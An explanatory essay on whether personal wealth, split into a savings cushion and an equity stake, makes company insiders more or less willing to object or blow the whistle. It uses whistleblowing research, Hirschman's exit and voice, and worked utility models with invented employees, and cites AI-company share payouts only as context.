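# Does personal wealth make insiders more willing to speak out?

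## The question and the terms it needs

Insiders, the people who work for an organisation or help to run it, often learn of misconduct before any regulator or journalist does. Their personal wealth may be one factor in whether they speak up. One prediction is that money makes insiders more independent, because someone who can live without the salary can afford to lose the job. The opposite prediction is that money gives them more to lose, because people at a successful company tend to hold much of their wealth in its shares. The question has practical importance at AI companies, where some staff have become rich very quickly. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* put the value of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at around $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

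Both predictions appear in *Organizational Dissidence*, an early and influential 1985 paper on whistleblowing by the management scholars Near and Miceli. They started from the theory that one party has power over another to the extent that the other depends on it. Employees depend heavily on an employer when they need the pay to live and have no other support. Near and Miceli therefore expected more reports from people who could find another job, or who had financial or emotional support from family and friends. But they expected fewer from older employees, who have put years into the organisation and may fear losing their "investments" in it. They also noted that employees who receive more than they think they deserve, or more than any other employer would offer, may feel indebted and so relatively powerless. That description fits a generous share grant well, though they were not writing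 about share grants. Near and Miceli offered these ideas as propositions for later researchers to test, and did not base them on measurements of anyone's wealth.

### Speaking, leaving and keeping quiet

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the field two of its basic terms, exit and voice, in 1970. Exit means leaving the organisation, quietly or with a stated reason. Voice means any attempt to change the organisation's conduct by objecting, whether internally or in public. Management scholars often use "voice" more narrowly. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, writes of "upward voice", in which employees volunteer suggestions, concerns or information about problems to someone above them. Hirschman's broader definition is more useful here because the question also covers open letters and press interviews.

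Whistleblowing is a kind of voice in which a current or former member of an organisation discloses wrongdoing to someone who may be able to stop it. Some scholars reserve the word for disclosures to outsiders, but Near and Miceli count internal reports too, because these also challenge the organisation's authority and show that somebody knows about the wrongdoing. They also require that the whistleblower lack the authority to stop the wrongdoing, so a rich chief executive who discovers a fraud and ends it is not a whistleblower. Counts of whistleblowers therefore leave out some of the wealthiest people who acted on what they knew.

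Principled dissent is an effort by a member of an organization to protest or change practices they think are morally wrong. It overlaps with whistleblowing but doesn't require disclosing anything. A chemist who tells a regulator that her company falsified its safety tests is a whistleblower. A colleague who signs an open letter objecting on principle to the sale of a legal pesticide is also dissenting, though he reveals no secret.

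Morrison defines silence as withholding concerns or information that an employee could have passed upward. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a summary of her review, adds that someone with nothing to say is not silent in this sense. Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon (2018), in *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence*, connect silence to both leaving and staying in Hirschman's scheme, since some employees leave because they have no means of being heard, and others stay, say nothing and hope that things improve.

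In *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan pooled earlier studies and found that voice and silence are independent rather than opposite ends of one scale. An employee may raise many concerns and still hold back the most dangerous one. They argue that voice depends more on whether people expect to have an impact, and silence more on psychological safety, the sense that one can speak without suffering for it. If wealth works by making people feel safe, it should mainly reduce silence, and may do little for someone who thinks nobody will listen.

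A 1981 survey of US federal employees, cited by Near and Miceli, gives some support for that last point. About 80% of respondents put the prospect of getting something changed among their two most important motives for reporting, compared with about 40% for protection from retaliation. These are stated motives, and government employees hold no shares in their employer, so the gap could be different at a company. Still, personal wealth is mostly relevant to protection from retaliation.

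### What different kinds of objection cost

Objecting inside the organisation seems the least risky way to speak out. The insider usually keeps the job and the shares, and risks only a promotion, a bonus or the next share grant. But Near and Miceli cite case studies of corporate whistleblowers, most of whom thought themselves loyal, took the matter to management first, were rebuffed and punished, and only then went outside. Cases like these come to light because the insider went outside, so they cannot show how often an internal objection ends well.

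An insider who reports to a regulator need not be named publicly, and many countries forbid employers from punishing insiders who do this, although that protection may be slow or incomplete. Part of the financial risk is that an investigation or a fine can lower the value of any shares the insider still holds.

Insiders take the greatest risk when they speak publicly while still employed. Their employer knows who spoke and may fire them, in which case they lose their salary and any unvested shares.

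A former employee has no job to lose at the company and has already given up the unearned shares. But a fall in the price of the shares he kept, a contract that penalises criticism, or the reaction of future employers can still deter him from speaking. Evidence about one way of speaking out is often weak evidence about another, because a person may be willing to use an internal hotline but not to contact a newspaper.

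### Cushion and stake

A single figure for net worth combines two kinds of wealth. An insider's cushion is the wealth they keep whatever the employer does, such as savings, a house, or the proceeds of shares already sold. Their stake is the wealth they could lose by dissenting. The first prediction is about the cushion and the second is about the stake, so both could be true of the same person.

The stake has two parts, unvested shares and vested shares. Companies usually promise shares to new staff and hand them over gradually, on a schedule called vesting. Employees who resign for any reason or are fired forfeit their unvested shares, so these shares discourage them from leaving or doing anything that might get them dismissed. Employees own their vested shares and normally keep them after leaving, but remain exposed to the share price until they sell, so these shares discourage only speech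 that could move the price.

Future salary belongs to neither part. A dissenter may lose it too, but how much that hurts depends largely on how soon another employer would make an offer.

### One employee from hiring to full sale

The example of an invented engineer, Ruth, shows how the proportions change. She joins a private company with $30,000 in savings and a promise of 40,000 shares that vest over four years. Her contract has a one-year cliff, the minimum service before any shares vest. She receives 10,000 shares on her first anniversary, then 2,500 every three months. The figures below ignore tax and assume that she spends her whole salary.

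| Time since hiring | What happens | Share price | Cushion | Stake: vested, unsold | Stake: unvested |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day 1 | Ruth joins | $5 | $30,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Month 11 | The cliff is a month away | $10 | $30,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Month 12 | First shares vest | $10 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Month 30 | Ruth sells 5,000 shares in a tender offer | $20 | $130,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
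| Month 42 | The company lists; lock-up begins | $50 | $130,000 | $1,500,000 | $250,000 |
| Month 48 | Lock-up ends; last shares vest | $40 | $130,000 | $1,400,000 | $0 |
| Later that day | Ruth sells everything | $40 | $1,530,000 | $0 | $0 |

In month 11 Ruth has $400,000 on paper, but if she resigned then, she would leave with only her $30,000. If she waited one more month, she would keep shares worth $100,000.

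Ruth gets her first large sum from the company in month 30, through a tender offer, an arranged sale in which staff of a private company may sell some of their shares. The company decides whether and when to hold one, and on what terms. In 2025, Anthropic let people with two years' service sell up to a fifth of their holdings, to a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Ruth's sale more than quadruples her cushion, but she still has $700,000 at stake.

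When the company lists, Ruth is a millionaire, but she is subject to a lock-up, a period after a stock-market listing during which staff may not sell their shares. The US securities regulator's investor guide, *Initial public offerings lockup agreements*, gives 180 days as the usual length. Cooley's *Early lock up releases overview and trends* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that companies use lock-ups because a rush of sales could depress the price, and because investors may take early selling by insiders as a sign that they lack confidence in the company. Cooley also describes a recent move towards earlier releases for employees. Mint reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing, but Ruth gets no early release.

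On listing day Ruth has $1.88 million on paper, and her cushion is about 7% of that. Suppose she goes to the press that week, her disclosure causes the share price's whole fall from $50 to $40, and the company dismisses her. She loses $300,000 on her vested shares and forfeits unvested shares worth $250,000 at the listing price, a total of more than four times her cushion. If she had resigned quietly, she would still have forfeited the $250,000 but kept the $1.5 million in vested shares. Few individual complaints would move a share price by a fifth, and her vested shares matter here only to the extent that speaking out lowers the price. How heavily Ruth weighs such a loss is a separate question, since people may feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain.

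Six months later she sells all her shares, which turns almost all of her stake into cushion. If a stake keeps people quiet, objections should cluster after sales like this one. In practice, a sale seldom ends an employee's stake so completely, because many employers grant more shares before the earlier ones have fully vested.

A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company, and employers often ask departing staff to accept one in return for a payment. An offer of $50,000 would have exceeded all of Ruth's savings in month 12. After the final sale, it is about 3% of what she has, and she can refuse it without much hardship. But if her contract also lets the company cancel vested shares when she breaks the clause or declines to sign, she could lose any vested shares she has not yet sold as well, and leaving the company would not free her to speak.

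### Why the question is hard to study

Suppose a researcher finds that richer employees object more often than poorer ones. Their wealth might explain the difference, but so might other things that tend to come with wealth. Statisticians call this problem confounding.

Rank is an obvious confounder, since senior people own more shares but also see more, know whom to approach and can expect a hearing. According to Near and Miceli, age discourages speaking out because older employees have more invested in the organisation, so a long-serving employee with a large shareholding might stay silent for reasons that have little to do with the shares. Talent is another confounder, because a company pays more to people it cannot easily replace and, as Near and Miceli point out, is also less free to punish them. They describe a laboratory study in which participants played unfairly treated employees,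 and those told that their position was critical were more willing to fight back. But the importance of the position varied together with other resources, so the experiment could not isolate its effect.

Belief in the company may be the most awkward of these factors. People who believe in a company are more likely to join early, accept shares in place of salary and hold on to them. They may also be slower to see its conduct as wrong, and therefore less likely to report it. Doubters have reason to sell whenever they can. A comparison of staff after a tender offer could then show that those with larger financial cushions criticise the company more, even if the money had changed nobody's behaviour, because doubt had led them both to sell and to criticise.

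Another difficulty is that silent insiders leave no record, so case histories begin with people who spoke. If 15 of 20 public critics are rich, but so are 750 of the 1,000 people who knew about the problem, the share is 75% in both groups. The critics' wealth is then no evidence that money gives people the independence to speak. Near and Miceli's own evidence on support from family and friends has the same weakness. They cite a study in which virtually all the whistleblowers had received emotional support, which means little without the matching figure for people who kept quiet.

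A survey can find some of the people who saw wrongdoing and stayed silent by asking employees across a workforce what they have seen. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, collected questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations and compared observers of wrongdoing who had reported it with those who had not. Observers with convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing were more likely to report it. This design is much better than a collection of famous cases, but it still depends on respondents recognising wrongdoing and admitting that they did not report it. A large shareholding might make either harder.

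Almost no study measures both an insider's net worth and their dissent. Researchers mostly use proxies such as rank, pay, stock options and unemployment benefits, which do not all represent the same thing. Unemployment benefits resemble a small cushion, because they provide income for a while after the job ends, while unvested stock options are a stake. High rank tends to bring some of both, along with authority and a reputation to protect, so it is a poor guide to the effect of money alone.

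## What an economic model says about the cost of speaking

Since so few data record wealth and dissent together, a calculation is a useful way to work out when money should free an insider and when it should keep her quiet. Economists would treat her decision as a comparison of expected gains and losses. She speaks if

*m* + (*p* × *b*) > *r* × *L*

The left-hand side is the value she places on speaking, which is the moral relief of having spoken, *m*, plus the probability that her objection changes the outcome, *p*, times the value she puts on that change, *b*. On the right-hand side, *r* is the probability that the company retaliates, and *L* is the utility she would lose if it did. Utility is economists' measure of how much an outcome matters to a person. Her wealth affects the decision mainly through *L*.

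Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, derives a similar condition for staff of Britain's National Health Service. A reporter gains *B* if management upholds the report, suffers a punishment *P* if management rejects it, and suffers a personal loss *c* either way. Reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds (*P* + *c*)/(*B* + *P*). If *B* is 10, *P* is 4 and *c* is 1, the chance must be above 36%. Cutting the punishment to 1 lowers that to 18%. Ercole's reporter gets no moral relief from a failed report, so someone certain of rejection always stays silent, whereas an insider with *m* in the inequality may speak even though she expects to achieve nothing.

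### Four insiders

Most people value an extra $10,000 less as they get richer, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Economists often model this by setting utility equal to the natural logarithm of wealth. An extra dollar then matters ten times as much to someone with $1 million as to someone with $10 million. The change in utility depends only on the percentage change in wealth, so losing half of one's wealth lowers utility by 0.69 units, whether the fall is from $2 million to $1 million or from $60 million to $30 million.

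The table applies this to four invented insiders. Each can expect to earn another $2 million elsewhere, whatever happens at the company, and the wealth columns include that sum. Retaliation means losing the whole stake. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Insider | Cushion | Stake | Wealth if silent | Wealth after retaliation | Share lost | Utility lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
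| A | 0.2 | 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 48% | 0.65 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 42% | 0.54 |
| C | 30 | 5 | 37 | 32 | 14% | 0.15 |
| D | 30 | 30 | 62 | 32 | 48% | 0.66 |

A's utility loss is ln(4.2/2.2), or 0.65. D is almost fifteen times as rich as A but just as constrained, because retaliation would take about half of what either of them has. C has the same cushion as D but is much freer to speak. With logarithmic utility, the loss depends only on the share of an insider's total wealth, including outside earnings, that is at stake.

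If the chance of retaliation is 50%, the expected cost of speaking is 0.32 for A, 0.27 for B, 0.07 for C and 0.33 for D. If all four value speaking at 0.2, meaning they would each give up 18% of their wealth to do it, only C speaks, because only C's expected cost is below 0.2.

A depends much more than D on the $2 million of outside earnings. If the company could also ruin an insider's career, wiping out those earnings along with the stake, A's loss would rise from 0.65 to 3.04, but D's only from 0.66 to 0.73. D's large cushion protects well against blacklisting but does little to offset the loss of $30 million in shares.

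### Does the result depend on the logarithm?

Personal wealth does make insiders considerably more willing to speak out. Economists use a number called relative risk aversion to describe how quickly the value of extra money declines as a person gets richer. At 0, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. A value of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility, and at higher values an extra dollar matters even less to the rich. The next table shows each insider's loss as a multiple of insider A's.

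| Relative risk aversion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| 1.24 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

At 2, D is much freer to speak than A, although both would lose about half their wealth. The comparison between C and D is more robust, because a bigger stake with the same cushion raises the cost of speaking in every row. B and C show that a bigger cushion with the same stake lowers that cost in every row except the first.

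The value of 1.24 comes from *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007), which compared people's incomes with their reported happiness in six surveys covering more than 50 countries. The estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the estimate for the combined sample fell to 1.24 after a correction for possible bias in how people use the happiness scale. But general surveys include few people with tens of millions of dollars, so applying the figure to D is a long extrapolation.

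Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, pooled 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that infer risk aversion from consumption and investment returns. After correcting for the tendency of researchers and journals to favour large estimates, they found an average of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. In an earlier version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), they also reported that studies of stockholders tend to find lower values, and warned that an average of 1 is not enough to justify the logarithm, because it makes people more willing to shift spending over time than they seem to be. Values somewhat above 1 therefore look at least as plausible as 1, and they would make D freer than A.

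The model also assumes that wealthier people would pay more to speak with a clear conscience. At a value of 0.2, A would pay about $760,000 and D would pay $11 million. If D would also pay only $760,000, she is much more constrained than A. It isn't obvious which assumption is more realistic, since some people may value a principle at a share of their wealth and others at a fixed amount.

### Shares that fall in price

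Insiders have less at risk if their shares are vested, because they normally keep those shares after a dismissal. Suppose D's $30 million is all in vested shares she cannot yet sell, and her disclosure lowers the share price by 20%. She loses $6 million, and her utility falls by 0.10 instead of 0.66. With the same price drop, A loses $400,000, and A's utility also falls by about 0.10. If the price drops by only 2%, utility falls by about 0.01 for each of them.

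Anonymity doesn't protect an insider from this loss, because her shares lose value no matter who exposes the problem. If she expects a journalist or a colleague to expose it soon, she can't protect her shares for long by keeping quiet.

### Small chances and silent colleagues

A poor chance of success can deter even a well-cushioned insider. If moral relief is 0.03, the value of changing the outcome is 0.5, and the chance of retaliation is still 50%, C speaks only if she sees at least a 9% chance of success, while A and D would need about 60%. If the chance is 5%, all four keep quiet.

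In Ercole's model, a report's chance of success depends heavily on colleagues. Anyone who backs a report has to give evidence, which invites scrutiny of their own conduct, so colleagues who privately believe the report may not support it. Management then sees an isolated complaint and rejects it. Legal protection for the reporter does not change the colleagues' reasoning, and Ercole concludes that it can produce more reports without producing more successful ones. The same limit should apply to a reporter's private wealth, which softens the punishment only for her. Ercole illustrates the theory with hospital scandals but does not test it statistically.

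Colleagues may also leave it to one another to speak out. Economists study this with the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but whoever acts bears a cost. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) gives the solution for *n* identical players, in which each acts with probability one minus the (*n* − 1)th root of the cost-to-benefit ratio.

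Suppose that ten people in A's position know of the wrongdoing, that any one of them could certainly stop it by speaking, that each values stopping it at 0.5, and that moral relief is zero. A lone insider would speak, because the expected cost is 0.32. With ten who know, each speaks with a probability of about 5%, and the chance that anyone speaks is 38%. For ten people in C's position, the figures are 19% and 88%. Diffused responsibility weakens the effect of a cushion on each person, but the cushion can still make a large difference to whether the wrongdoing comes out.

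Campos-Mercade tested the theory in a laboratory, where participants could pay to stop another participant from losing money. Most helped immediately when they were alone, but waited longer in groups of two and longest in groups of four. Contrary to the theory, victims in larger groups were more likely to get help. About 30% of participants never helped anyone, and a larger group was less likely to consist only of them.

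*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that is closer to an insider's situation. One player divided a pot of money, and only some of the others, the insiders, knew how big it was. When insiders had nothing to gain by revealing its size, close to 60% revealed it if nobody else could, but only 20% did if another insider could too. When they stood to gain money by speaking, having another insider made no such difference.

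### How a company can buy silence

The calculations so far take the stake as given, but a company can also create one deliberately. In *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (2005), Friebel and Guriev modelled a chief executive who creates a stake to hide false accounts. They published a later version as *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms* (2012).

Their chief executive oversees two division managers. Each division produces either 1 or 0, and effort raises the chance of success. The chief executive holds shares that he can sell early, and outside investors believe the earnings he reports, so he gains by exaggerating. When one division succeeds and the other fails, he reports a total of 2. The manager of the failed division can prove that this is false. She threatens to tell investors, and he pays her not to. The bribe is

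*g* × *a* / (1 − *g* × (1 − *a* − *k*))

where *g* is her bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1, *a* is the fraction of the company that he can sell early, and *k* is the fraction that he must hold for the long term. In their worked example, *g* is 0.5, *a* is 7.8% and *k* is zero, which gives a bribe of about 7% of a successful division's output. The bribe grows with the shares he can sell early and shrinks with those he must keep.

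Paying people whose divisions fail gives them less reason to work hard, and a chief executive who plans to exaggerate anyway has less reason to reward effort. In the example, each division's chance of success falls from 50% to 31%. The company's eventual value drops from 0.5 to 0.083, but investors who believe the false report pay a price based on a value of 1.287. The original shareholders prefer the deception if they intend to keep less than 65% of the company.

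The chief executive can secure the manager's silence before she threatens to speak out, by writing into her contract a bonus that depends on the short-term share price. She would lose the bonus if she exposed the lie. He could also promote her, or overlook misconduct of her own. Friebel and Guriev suggest that the wish to keep employees quiet may help explain why companies give stock options to fairly junior staff. They acknowledge a rival explanation, that options help to retain employees. Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence* reports that companies that misreported their finances granted staff more options, but both explanations could still hold.

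Friebel and Guriev use Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, as their example. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, sent the chairman a memo about the accounts and asked whether those who hadn't become rich there could afford to stay. Friebel and Guriev see her as one of the few insiders who objected, and note that these insiders had missed out on the stock-option windfall. But they chose the case because it fits their argument, and her memo did not reach outsiders before the collapse.

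The managers in this model are risk-neutral, meaning that every dollar is worth the same to them, so their savings don't affect the bribe needed to keep them quiet. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar matters less to someone richer, so the bribe rises with the manager's cushion of savings. Someone who values speaking at 0.2, and has a 50% chance of losing her shares if she speaks, would keep quiet for a stake of about $1.1 million if she had A's cushion, but would need nearly $16 million if she had D's. A company with a great deal to hide might still pay that much.

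Buying silence also costs the chief executive more when more managers can prove the fraud, even if each of them hopes that somebody else will speak. If each manager has the same bargaining power as in the example, the chief executive keeps half of the gain from silence when one manager can prove the fraud, and a third when two can.

### What the inequality leaves out

This model treats moral relief as a single number, but people report wrongdoing for different reasons. In *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) modeled several psychological theories of motive and found that the best policy for a regulator depends on which theory is right. The effect of wealth might also depend on the motive. It could matter little to an angry employee who wants revenge but a lot to a worried one who needs to feel safe.

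Money can change the motive for speaking out. Stikeleather (2013), in *The Economic and Behavioral Effects of Offering Financial Rewards for Internal Whistle-Blowing*, studied workers who could report theft from their employer. Explicit rewards led to more reports but weakened the workers' non-financial motivation to help. He also draws on earlier research in which generous wages made workers more willing to do their employer a favour. The employer was the victim in his experiment, but when the employer is the wrongdoer, gratitude for generous pay could discourage reporting, as Near and Miceli expected of employees who feel indebted. The right-hand side of the inequality has no term for this effect.

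The logarithm also measures a loss only by the wealth that remains, but people may feel the loss more sharply when they already think of the shares as their own. The inequality does not account for an insider who has already decided to resign. She will lose her unvested shares whether or not she speaks, so she does not put them at risk by explaining why she left.

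## Leaving or objecting: what wealth does to each

The inequality compares speaking out with staying silent, but an insider who dislikes what her company is doing can also resign quietly. Wealth makes that easier too, so whether a rich insider objects depends partly on how attractive leaving is. The standard account of the choice between leaving and objecting is Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

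The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts the Nigerian puzzle that Hirschman started from. The state railways performed poorly even though trucks competed with them for freight, which should have made managers improve. The businesses with cargo to ship, which had the most reason to complain, quickly switched to trucks, so the railways lost their most demanding critics. Because the government subsidised the railways, their managers didn't much mind losing the revenue.

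He saw the same danger in American public schools. If a school gets worse, the parents who care most about education may move their children to private schools. Their departure might prompt administrators to act, but the school loses the people most likely to press for improvement. Private schools charge fees, so wealth partly determines who leaves, and poorer parents who care just as much have to stay and argue.

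A company could lose its critics in the same way. If the employees most troubled by its conduct can also afford to lose the job, they may be the first to leave, and the colleagues who remain will be less troubled or more dependent on their pay. Each resignation may be reasonable, but together they leave a workforce less likely to object.

### Threats and loyalty

Being able to leave can also strengthen an insider's objections, because a manager has more reason to listen to someone who might quit. The threat of leaving is believable only if the insider has enough savings to afford it. A large block of unvested shares makes it less believable, because the manager knows what the insider would forfeit. But if leaving is too easy, the insider may not bother to argue first.

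Hirschman also noticed that when organisations punish people for leaving, members may avoid even mentioning that they might leave, since the organisation might punish the threat too. Unvested shares can have a milder version of this effect. An employee who says she may resign over a product launch gives her employer a reason to leave her out of the next share grant.

In Hirschman's theory, loyalty is an attachment that keeps people from leaving as soon as something better comes along. He valued it because it can keep the most demanding members around long enough for their objections to work. But it has to have a limit, because a manager who is sure an employee will never leave can ignore her.

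### Three choices for two insiders

The earlier calculation can be extended to resignation. Insiders B and C each have a $5 million stake, but B has a cushion of $5 million and C has one of $30 million. Suppose that the whole stake is unvested, so resigning forfeits it for certain, while objecting from inside carries a 50% chance of losing it. Suppose also that a public explanation would cost either of them half of the $2 million they could earn elsewhere, because some employers avoid known critics. With logarithmic utility, the expected losses are:

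| Choice | What she gives up | B's loss | C's loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stay and object | A 50% chance of losing the stake | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Resign quietly | The stake | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Resign and say why | The stake and $1 million of later earnings | 0.69 | 0.18 |

C's extra $25 million reduces the loss from every choice, but it reduces the loss from resigning quietly by 0.39 and the loss from staying to object by only 0.20. It helps more with resigning because that loss is certain.

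That difference can lead someone who would otherwise object to leave quietly. Suppose both women value objecting from inside at 0.30 and having no further part in the wrongdoing at 0.45. B would gain 0.03 by objecting and lose 0.09 by resigning, so she stays and objects. C would gain 0.23 by objecting but 0.30 by resigning, so she resigns. Only B, the poorer of the two, objects. If they valued having no further part in the wrongdoing at only 0.35, both would stay and object.

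C would explain her resignation publicly if she valued doing so at more than about 0.03, whereas B would need to value it at more than 0.15. So a financial cushion makes it much easier to explain a resignation publicly. But C may still say nothing if she wants to stay on good terms with her former colleagues.

A company learns little from a quiet resignation. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, an essay that draws on Hirschman, points out that exit is an ambiguous signal because it may not reveal what went wrong, while voice conveys a lot of information. The ambiguity is probably worse when the person leaving is rich, because her managers can assume she wanted a rest or left because she could afford to.

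### Tests among employees

Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, turned Hirschman's ideas into predictions about dissatisfied employees. They added neglect, meaning lateness, absence or lack of effort, and narrowed Hirschman's concept of loyalty to waiting patiently for things to get better. An employee who waits like this may be silent in Morrison's sense.

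Their theory has three causes: how satisfied employees were before the problem arose, how much they have invested in the job, and how good their alternatives are. Investments are things an employee would lose by leaving, such as seniority, specialised training, friends at work and unvested retirement money, so they include a kind of stake. Alternatives include other jobs, early retirement and not working at all. One survey question was whether respondents had enough money to tide them over while they looked for another job. This is close to asking about a cushion, but it was only one question among many.

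Rusbult and colleagues expected good alternatives to increase both exit and voice, because they give people the option to leave and the power to press for change. They expected investments to reduce exit and increase voice, because people with a lot invested in a job have a reason to repair it.

In the first study, 128 students imagined working in an office where a manager contradicted the instructions they had already received. Some read that they had an attractive job offer, and others that they had a poor one. The attractive offer raised the average tendency to leave from 2.44 to 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 9. It raised the tendency to object from 6.21 to 6.75, an increase about a sixth as large. Imagining two years in the job instead of two months slightly reduced the tendency to leave and had no clear effect on the tendency to object.

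In another study, 80 students worked in a mock newsroom, where the task got harder and the supervisor's comments got harsher. Half had a well-paid alternative task available, and half had a poorly paid one. At the end, each student chose one of four memos to send to the supervisor. Among the 40 with a well-paid alternative, 16 asked to transfer and 11 asked to discuss changes. Among the 40 with a poorly paid one, 8 asked to transfer and 12 asked to discuss changes. The better alternative doubled the number who asked to leave and made almost no difference to the number who objected, although students who had it scored slightly higher on speaking up in a questionnaire.

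Data from real employees gave more support to the idea that independence encourages voice. Rusbult and colleagues sent questionnaires to 864 union members at a large communications company, and 473 replied. Those with better alternatives reported more voice and more interest in leaving, with links of similar strength. Those with larger investments reported more voice and less interest in leaving. But satisfaction, investments and alternatives together accounted for about a third of the variation in exit and only 8% of the variation in voice. The survey also measured thoughts of quitting and job searches, which don't always end in a resignation.

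Farrell and Rusbult's *Exploring the exit, voice, loyalty, and neglect typology* (1992) later pooled five studies from their own research programme. The table compares the results.

| Test | People | Better alternatives | Larger investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined office | 128 students | More exit, more voice | Less exit, no clear effect on voice |
| Company survey | 473 employees | More exit, more voice | Less exit, more voice |
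| Newsroom questionnaires | 80 students | More exit, more voice | No clear effect on either |
| Farrell and Rusbult's pooled results | Five studies | More exit, more voice | More voice, no reliable effect on exit |

The last column counts against the idea that a stake keeps people quiet. Rusbult and Lowery, in *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, found the same pattern in a 1979 survey of US federal employees. Those with larger investments were more inclined to speak up and less inclined to leave.

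Most of the objections in these studies carried little risk, however. The students considered talking to a supervisor or suggesting a change. In the company survey, one of the five voice questions was about willingness to blow the whistle and another was about going to an outside agency such as a union, but the other three were about ordinary efforts to improve the workplace. An employee with a pension at stake has good reason to make such efforts. A shareholder has good reason to get a dangerous defect fixed before customers discover it, but much less reason to tell a newspaper about it. A financial stake in the company could therefore make insiders more willing to object privately but less willing to do so publicly.

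### Why voice is harder to predict than exit

Withey and Cooper reported a less encouraging result in *Predicting Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (1989). They surveyed two groups of employees over time and tested whether their responses depended on how burdensome each response would be, how likely it was to work, and how attractive the workplace was. These factors predicted exit better than they predicted voice. Saunders and colleagues (1992) judged that research inspired by Hirschman generally supported his ideas, but cited Withey and Cooper for the view that the support was weakest on employee voice.

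Withey and Cooper suspected that researchers had not defined voice precisely enough, and Rusbult and colleagues' data support this. The exit questions in the imagined office scored 0.89 and the voice questions only 0.45 on a common measure of consistency, where 1 means people answer related questions in perfect agreement. As Rusbult and colleagues noted, someone who takes a problem to a supervisor won't necessarily object in other ways. Dowding, John and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, reviewed work in several fields and called the results "somewhat disappointing". They thought researchers needed to separate different kinds of exit and voice before they could test how the two are related.

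Researchers also disagree about loyalty. Rusbult and colleagues treat it as a constructive response that rises with satisfaction, but the loyal employees in Withey and Cooper's study looked more like people who felt trapped. An insider waiting for her shares to vest could easily give the same answers as one devoted to the company, because both stay and neither complains.

Research on pay adds a reason to doubt that people stay because they are being heard. A well-known argument is that unions reduce resignations by giving workers a voice. *Unionization, Compensation, and Voice Effects on Quits and Retention*, by Delery, Gupta and colleagues, tested this argument among trucking companies. Unionised companies had fewer resignations, stronger channels for complaints, and better pay and benefits. With pay and benefits taken into account, the link between unions and resignations was no longer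 statistically significant, and the complaint channels explained nothing further. A low resignation rate may therefore reflect a company's pay and benefits more than how well it treats its critics.

Research on customers can test whether people complain less when they can easily leave. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, developed a model in which complaints are more likely in markets with few competitors, and found support for it in tweets to major US airlines. This fits Hirschman's railway example better than Rusbult and colleagues' survey, in which people with better alternatives objected more. But a passenger who complains about a late flight risks almost nothing, whereas an employee may need an alternative before she dares to complain. If that alternative is good enough, she may leave without complaining.

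### Resigning in protest

A resignation with a public explanation combines exit and voice. Such resignations were rare among the senior American officials studied in *Resignation in Protest* (1975), by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck. Of those who had resigned since 1900, fewer than one in ten had publicly protested against the policy they disagreed with. The others left quietly, often with friendly letters to the president, even when they had serious objections.

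Weisband and Franck attributed this largely to officials' prospects after resigning. An American cabinet member has no seat in Congress, so resigning takes away the platform as well as the job. Many officials hoped to return to law firms or companies, or to serve a later president, and all of these prospective employers valued a reputation for loyalty to the team. Officials who protested in public seldom held such high office again. British ministers were more likely to explain why they had resigned. They kept their seats in Parliament, where custom allowed them a resignation speech, and had a better chance of returning to government.

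Many senior American officials had come from lucrative careers in law or business, so it is unlikely that most kept quiet because they needed a government salary. They had future appointments and friendships with old colleagues to protect. Savings can replace lost earnings, as they do for C, but can't secure either of these. The comparison with Britain suggests that a platform and a tolerable future may matter more than savings. But the two political systems differ in many other ways, and the comparison may not extend to company employees, who don't serve a president or have a Parliament to return to.

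### Staying to keep influence

Some insiders stay because they think they can do more good inside. They may learn of a decision while it can still be changed and know which argument will persuade the people making it. If they resign, their replacements might be less careful. An insider who expects to influence several important decisions could reasonably let a minor one pass, since objecting to everything may use up her colleagues' patience or get her dismissed before the decision that matters most.

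This argument can apply even to someone with $30 million in the bank. It may even be stronger for her, because her freedom to leave makes a threat to quit credible. A wealthy insider who stays is not necessarily protecting her shares.

An insider who keeps quiet this year to preserve her influence for next year will have the same reason to keep quiet next year, and she may never use it. Hirschman saw that this problem could get worse as an organisation's conduct did. The more harm the organisation threatens to cause, the more important it seems to have a decent person inside, so she becomes more convinced that she must stay to prevent the worst just when the case for leaving is strongest.

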